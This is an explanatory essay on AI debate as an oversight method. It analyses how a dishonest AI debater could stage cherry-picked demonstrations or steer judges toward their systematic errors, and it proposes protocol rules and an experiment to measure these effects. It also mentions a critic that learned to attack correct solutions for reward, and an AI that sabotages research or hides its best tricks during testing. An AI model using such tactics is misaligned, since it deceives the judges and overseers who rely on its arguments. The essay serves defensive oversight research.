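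Debates with AI judges could apply this rule more strictly than a court can, because jurors can't forget a diagram they have seen. If a debater says that a replay is only an illustration, the designers can delete it from the transcript and have a fresh copy of the judge, which never saw the replay, give the verdict. A debater who objects to the deletion was probably relying on the replay as evidence.

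In some circumstances, a judge may also tell jurors that they can assume evidence a party failed to produce was unfavourable to it. In the child-seat case, the Tenth Circuit explained that the evidence generally has to exist, and that the party has to control it and withhold it from an opponent who can't get it elsewhere. Those conditions suit a debater whose replay log has gaps, and they protect an honest debater from losing because of a record that nobody ever made.

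Small differences in conditions needn't rule out a check. A guide from the New York State Courts says that inconsequential differences affect the weight of the evidence, not whether the jury may see it. The guide also describes cases in which courts refused to let defendants demonstrate their voices because the defendants could have faked a speech defect. A debater who gives the old program a practice run before the replay has similar control over the result, even if every visible condition matches.

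### Letting the judge or the opponent choose

Drawing at random is safer than letting the judge choose, and it takes no more effort. A judge who chooses from the whole archive without knowing the results may do almost as well, but people's choices are often predictable, and a debater who knows what this judge tends to pick can arrange the archive to exploit that.

Letting the opponent choose the check works well for claims that something always happens. But for a claim about most jobs, it leads back to a tie, because each debater chooses a job on which its own program wins.

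Rejecting jobs works better than choosing them. In some trials, lawyers on each side may strike potential jurors from a list, which the University of Copenhagen mentions as a possible application of research on selected samples. Suppose the judge draws five jobs at random, each debater strikes two, and the judge replays the one that is left. The dishonest debater strikes jobs that the new program wins, and the honest debater strikes jobs that the old one wins. The remaining job is therefore a win for whichever program won at least three of the five.

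The single replay therefore always matches the majority of the five jobs, and the judge is right 99.1% of the time after watching only one. This works only if the honest debater knows the results. If the honest debater doesn't know them and has to strike two jobs at random before its opponent strikes, the dishonest debater can leave a job that the old program won, unless the new program won all three remaining jobs. The judge's accuracy then falls to 73%, which is worse than with one random job and no striking.

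The discussion so far has assumed that the judge reads every replay correctly. Hilton and Irving (2025), writing for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), consider a judge who makes systematic mistakes on certain questions. They assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody designing the debate knows which ones. Even if ε is tiny, debaters might learn to steer the debate towards those questions.

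Suppose that for ten of the archived jobs, the log includes hours when the computer was switched off, and the judge mistakes them for running time. A randomly chosen job has a 1% chance of being one of these ten. But a dishonest debater who knows about this mistake can show the judge one of them every time, so that the judge is wrong about every job it sees despite being right about 99% of the archive.

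Hilton and Irving propose letting the opponent overrule the judge on a limited fraction of questions. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob first commits to a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds despite errors on any such fraction of questions.

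In the scheduling dispute, an honest Bob would mark the ten jobs with misleading logs and correct the judge's reading of them. A dishonest Bob could use the same power against ten genuine wins for the new program, but an honest Alice would still have 890 others. So the rule does little harm to a claim that rests on many jobs, and it stops a dishonest Alice from benefiting by finding the few that the judge misreads.

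Bob's rule may be too long to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, one question at a time, whether it would mark that question. The judge can put randomly drawn questions to the copy to check that it doesn't mark too many. Hilton and Irving acknowledge that the copy might have to work out a lot in advance, and they don't know how to avoid this.

They also point out that the fraction ε depends on which questions it is measured over. People may be reliable on the questions they normally meet but unreliable on the strange ones that trained debaters come up with. An agreed pool helps because, when the judge draws at random from the 1,000 jobs, the jobs it sees follow the same distribution as the pool, so designers can estimate the judge's error rate by testing it on a sample. That estimate no longer applies once debaters choose what the judge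 sees.

### When one rare fault matters

Strict rules may exclude the check that the judge most needs to see. Suppose the question is whether the new program ever damages a job's results, and the honest debater knows that it damaged exactly one archived job, number 612. Five random draws would include job 612 in one debate out of 200. Even then, a dishonest opponent could strike it, or mark it as unreliable under Hilton and Irving's rule. A random sample of 300 jobs would take the judge days to watch and would still miss that job 70% of the time.

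This is a convincing objection to using random draws for every question. When one case can settle a claim, debaters should be free to pick that case, as long as the judge can confirm the result. The designers have to stop a dishonest debater from using this exception for ordinary hand-picking. They can require a debater to quote the claim its check would refute, and let the opponent withdraw or narrow that claim before the check is run. An honest debater that carelessly wrote "always" can then change it to "on most jobs", and the judge no longer needs to watch the replay.

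Practical decisions often combine both kinds of claim. Suppose the firm is deciding which program to use. The new one saves an average of one minute per job, or 1,000 minutes across the archive, but repairing job 612 takes 2,000 minutes, so the fault, though rare, makes the old program the better choice. If the repair took ten minutes, the fault would hardly matter, but a dishonest debater could present it just as dramatically and surprise the judge just as much.

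The judge therefore has to find out how common the fault is and how much harm it does, and a hand-picked check can't show the first. Randomly chosen checks aren't much use either when the fault is this rare, because it takes about 300 clean replays to be 95% sure that a fault affects fewer than one job in 100. It is quicker to have the debater list every job that the fault affects and let the opponent challenge any false entry.

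Letting a single check decide the debate is also risky, because misreading it would reverse the verdict. One commenter on Hilton and Irving's post notes that people can often answer more accurately if they spend more, for example on a team with more expertise and time. That would be too expensive for every replay but affordable for one. Before the judge accepts that the new program damaged job 612, someone other than the debater should run the job again on a clean machine, and the opponent should be able to inspect the output.

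## Testing a debate protocol against staged demonstrations

Nobody seems to have tested these rules on judges who face a dishonest demonstration. No published experiment appears to have had a dishonest debater ask a judge for a prediction, run a genuine check that contradicts the prediction, and argue from the result.

Existing experiments each cover part of the problem. Ranney and Clark's students made estimates before they saw cherry-picked figures, but they heard no opponent. In Irving and colleagues' pixel game, opposing debaters chose the evidence, but the judge was an image classifier that made no predictions. Liu and colleagues came closest, with human judges, opposing debaters and deliberate manipulation that moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. But their debaters argued only in words, so no judge made a prediction or saw a check.

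### Setting up the conditions

An experiment on staged demonstrations could vary four things.

| What varies | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Who demonstrates | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
| Prediction | Judge predicts, then sees the result | Judge sees the result, then says what it would have expected |
| Rebuttal | Opponent replies after the demonstration | Opponent gets the same number of words before it |
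| Choice of check | Debater picks from the pool | Experimenter draws at random |

Together these make 16 conditions. Another group of judges should read debates with no demonstration at all, as a baseline.

The experimenter has to know the correct answer to score the verdict and tell which debater was honest. They also have to know the result of every check in the pool to tell whether a demonstration was unrepresentative. An archive like the one in the scheduling dispute is suitable because the experimenter can replay all 1,000 jobs beforehand. Both debaters should see the full results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that lying means arguing for something the speaker believes is false, and a model defending the wrong answer may believe it.

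Both debaters need the same opportunity to give demonstrations. Suppose only the dishonest debater could run replays, and errors rose by nine points. A designer might then ban demonstrations, even though an honest debater with the same freedom would have lowered errors by fifteen points. Liu and colleagues avoided this mistake by giving each tactic to each side in turn, which let them separate the tactic's effect from the strength of the case.

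When judges make predictions, giving both debaters equal opportunity isn't quite enough, because a judge who correctly expects the new program to win will be surprised by the dishonest debater's replay but not by the honest one's. If every judge started out right, only the dishonest debater could produce a failed prediction, so the experiment also needs judges who start out wrong. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. In the scheduling example, the experimenter could give judges true background information that points to the faster program in half of the disputes and to the slower one in the rest.

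The opponent must see the demonstration before it writes its rebuttal. Pasting a demonstration into a finished debate, as Liu and colleagues did with their rewritten arguments, would leave it unchallenged. The opponent also needs access to the same pool.

A test also needs to control for speaking order. Judges in the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a much bigger gap than the manipulation produced. But there were only four stories, and each always used the same speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain the gap. Running every dispute in both orders would separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

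### What to measure

The simplest measure is how often the judge picks the right answer. Carro and colleagues also asked for confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate, and showed each person only one debate. That limit matters even more when testing staged demonstrations, because a judge who has just learned that one replay was hand-picked will be suspicious of the next.

Dishonest demonstrations target judges who start out right, and average accuracy can hide how many of them end up wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) counts these harmful reversals separately. In its experiments on COVID-19 claims, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a lone consultant argued against their initial answer.

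AI judges can report a probability too, but it may be unreliable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo gave overconfident probabilities when asked for them directly, so the researchers fine-tuned it on human verdicts first. Newer models may do better, but an experimenter should check the judge's probabilities against known answers before relying on them.

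Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a debater would do better by lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery illustrate this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) with a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI system argues. They let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a set of maths problems, and it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The trusting judge would therefore be right just as often, even though a lie would have earned the same reward.

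They propose measuring the agent score difference, or ASD, where the agent is the AI system under supervision:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent argues for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, compared with zero for the trusting judge.

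The ASD can reveal an effect of demonstrations that judge accuracy misses. Suppose that without any replays, the judge ends the scheduling debate 80% confident in the new program, whether the agent is honest or dishonest. Then p(true) is 0.8, p(false) is 0.2 and the ASD is 1.39. Now let the agent run a replay. An honest agent's replay raises the judge's confidence in the new program to 90%, and a dishonest agent's replay lowers it to 60%, so p(false) is 0.4 and the ASD falls to 0.81. The judge still sides with the right program every time, so accuracy stays at 100%, but lying has become more rewarding relative to honesty.

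Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2 and avoids infinite scores when a probability is zero.

| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument from one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, where the judge can ask questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

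Debate did best, but its lead over the unaided judge was small. A score of 1.24 corresponds to giving the true answer an average probability of about 81%, and 1.42 to about 86%. Longer debates made no significant difference. Consultancy did far worse than no help, which suggests that questioning a lone AI system made this judge easier to manipulate. This is a reason to be cautious about demonstrations, because a debater who asks the judge for a prediction also draws the judge into an exchange. Some debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked, but none staged a check.

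Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also look at the worst ASD a protocol produces. This would help with staged demonstrations because a debater trained to win will keep using whichever one works best, even if the others are harmless.

### How many judges

Suppose judges are wrong half the time without a demonstration, and a staged one raises the error rate by as much as the manipulation in the detective debates, to 58.6%. The usual formula for the number of judges in each condition is

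n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. With 0.5 and 0.586, the formula gives about 520 judges per condition.

| Error rate with the demonstration (50% without) | Judges per condition |
|---|---|
| 70% | 90 |
| 65% | 170 |
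| 58.6% | 520 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 52.9% | 4,660 |

The last row uses a shift of 2.9 points, the lower end of the confidence interval that Liu and colleagues reported. An experimenter who plans for a shift of 8.6 points could easily miss one that small.

Liu and colleagues needed only 369 people because they compared debates in which one side used the tactic with debates in which the other side did. If a tactic moves verdicts 8.6 points towards its user, those two groups differ by 17.2 points, which takes only about 130 judges per group to detect. The same comparison would show, with relatively few judges, whether demonstrations sway judges at all. Finding out whether they help the honest debater more than the dishonest one would still require the baseline group.

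Sixteen conditions with 520 judges each would take 8,320 people. An experimenter who only wants the average effect of each factor would need 1,040, because every judge then counts towards all four comparisons. But the interesting questions are about combinations, such as whether rebuttal cancels the effect of a failed prediction. Detecting an 8.6-point difference between two effects takes four times as many judges as detecting one effect of that size, or about 4,200.

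A sensible first experiment would let debaters pick their checks, always ask for a prediction, and vary only who demonstrates and whether the opponent can reply. Including the baseline, it would need five groups and 2,600 judges in total. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict, so at their rates the judges' pay would be at most $13,000. The experiment would probably cost more, because watching a replay takes time and Liu and colleagues had to exclude about 8% of their participants.

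These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. If hundreds of people watch the same replay, the experiment gives a precise result for that replay but little evidence about others, so researchers should spread the judges over many disputes and demonstrations.

The problem is worse with AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a single vote from one small model was right 46.3% of the time. Taking the majority of five votes raised this only to 48.2%, because the votes tended to be wrong together. So 520 verdicts from one model on the same debate can't replace verdicts from 520 judges. An experimenter should use hundreds of different disputes and several models.

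### Prompted and trained debaters

The easiest way to get a dishonest debater is to tell a model to defend the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well current models can imitate dishonesty on request. Two findings suggest that they do it badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models persuade better when they argue for what they believe. And when Costello and colleagues told a model to promote conspiracy theories while staying accurate, it sometimes argued against the theories instead.

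Training can also teach debaters tactics they were never prompted to use. Kenton and colleagues told a critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because attacks earned more reward. A prompted debater would have to guess what persuades judges, while one trained to win might discover that they never question a shortlist of exactly 12 jobs, or that a failed prediction works best just before the final speech.

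If prompted debaters fool the judge, the protocol has a problem, but it may still be unsafe if they fail. An experimenter can make their failure better evidence of safety by having each debater draft many demonstrations, testing the drafts on a separate set of AI judges, and showing people only the most effective ones. Both debaters should get the same number of drafts. A stronger test would train the debaters against an AI judge and then have people judge them, although tricks that work on the AI judge may not work on people.

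The experiment measures how much a debater could gain by staging a dishonest demonstration, and so how strong its incentive to mislead is. Neither kind of test shows how often a trained debater would choose to mislead, because training might make honesty the easier way to win, as the designers of debate hope.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by running misleading experiments. The developers would train the system through debate and argue that this makes it answer correctly in all but a small fraction of cases.

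That argument fails if human judges make too many systematic errors. Random errors should average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest gathering evidence from trial debates on questions with known answers. They concede that nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, and that good results on such questions may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify.

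A test of demonstrations could supply some of this evidence if it resembled the work the system will do. The debaters could argue about training methods instead of scheduling programs, disputing which of two methods does better on most of 1,000 benchmark problems. The experimenter would know every result. The developers would also need evidence that the debaters weren't holding back their best tricks during the test. One idea in the sketch is to freeze one debater, keep training the other against it, and see whether the frozen one's reward falls. Here the experimenter could freeze the honest debater and keep training the dishonest one. If the dishonest one wins more and more often, the original test underestimated the danger.

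The wording of the debate question also matters. Buhl and colleagues propose checking each finished research paper with debates on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. They note that true but subtly misleading claims might get through. A hand-picked benchmark result is one such claim. They would run several debates on each paper and use it only if it passed them all. If each debate independently had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a false paper, only one false paper in 1,000 would pass three debates. But repeating the debate wouldn't help if the same hand-picked result fooled every judge.

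### Results that should change the rules

The designer should decide before the experiment which results would change the protocol.

| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Dishonest demonstrations raise errors, but a rebuttal removes the increase | Guarantee a reply after every demonstration |
| A rebuttal doesn't remove the increase, but random draws do | Require random draws for claims about most cases |
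| Neither removes it | Make debaters agree on the check and its meaning beforehand |
| Asking for a prediction lowers the ASD | Stop debaters from asking for predictions |
| The ASD is higher when debaters pick than with random draws | Let debaters keep picking |

The last result is a real possibility, and a designer who measured only the harm from dishonest demonstrations would never see it.

One very effective demonstration should also lead to a change to the protocol, even if the average looks fine. The experimenter has to first retest it on new judges, since picking the worst of many results is itself a form of cherry-picking. If 100 demonstrations each fooled judges half the time, and 20 judges saw each one, there would be an 88% chance that at least one demonstration fooled 15 or more of its judges.

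Finding no significant difference isn't a reason to leave the rules alone. With 520 judges per condition, the margin of error on the difference is about six points either way, so dishonest demonstrations could add five points to the error rate without the test detecting it. A designer who can accept an increase of at most three points would need about 2,100 judges per condition to rule out a larger one, even if the measured difference were zero.
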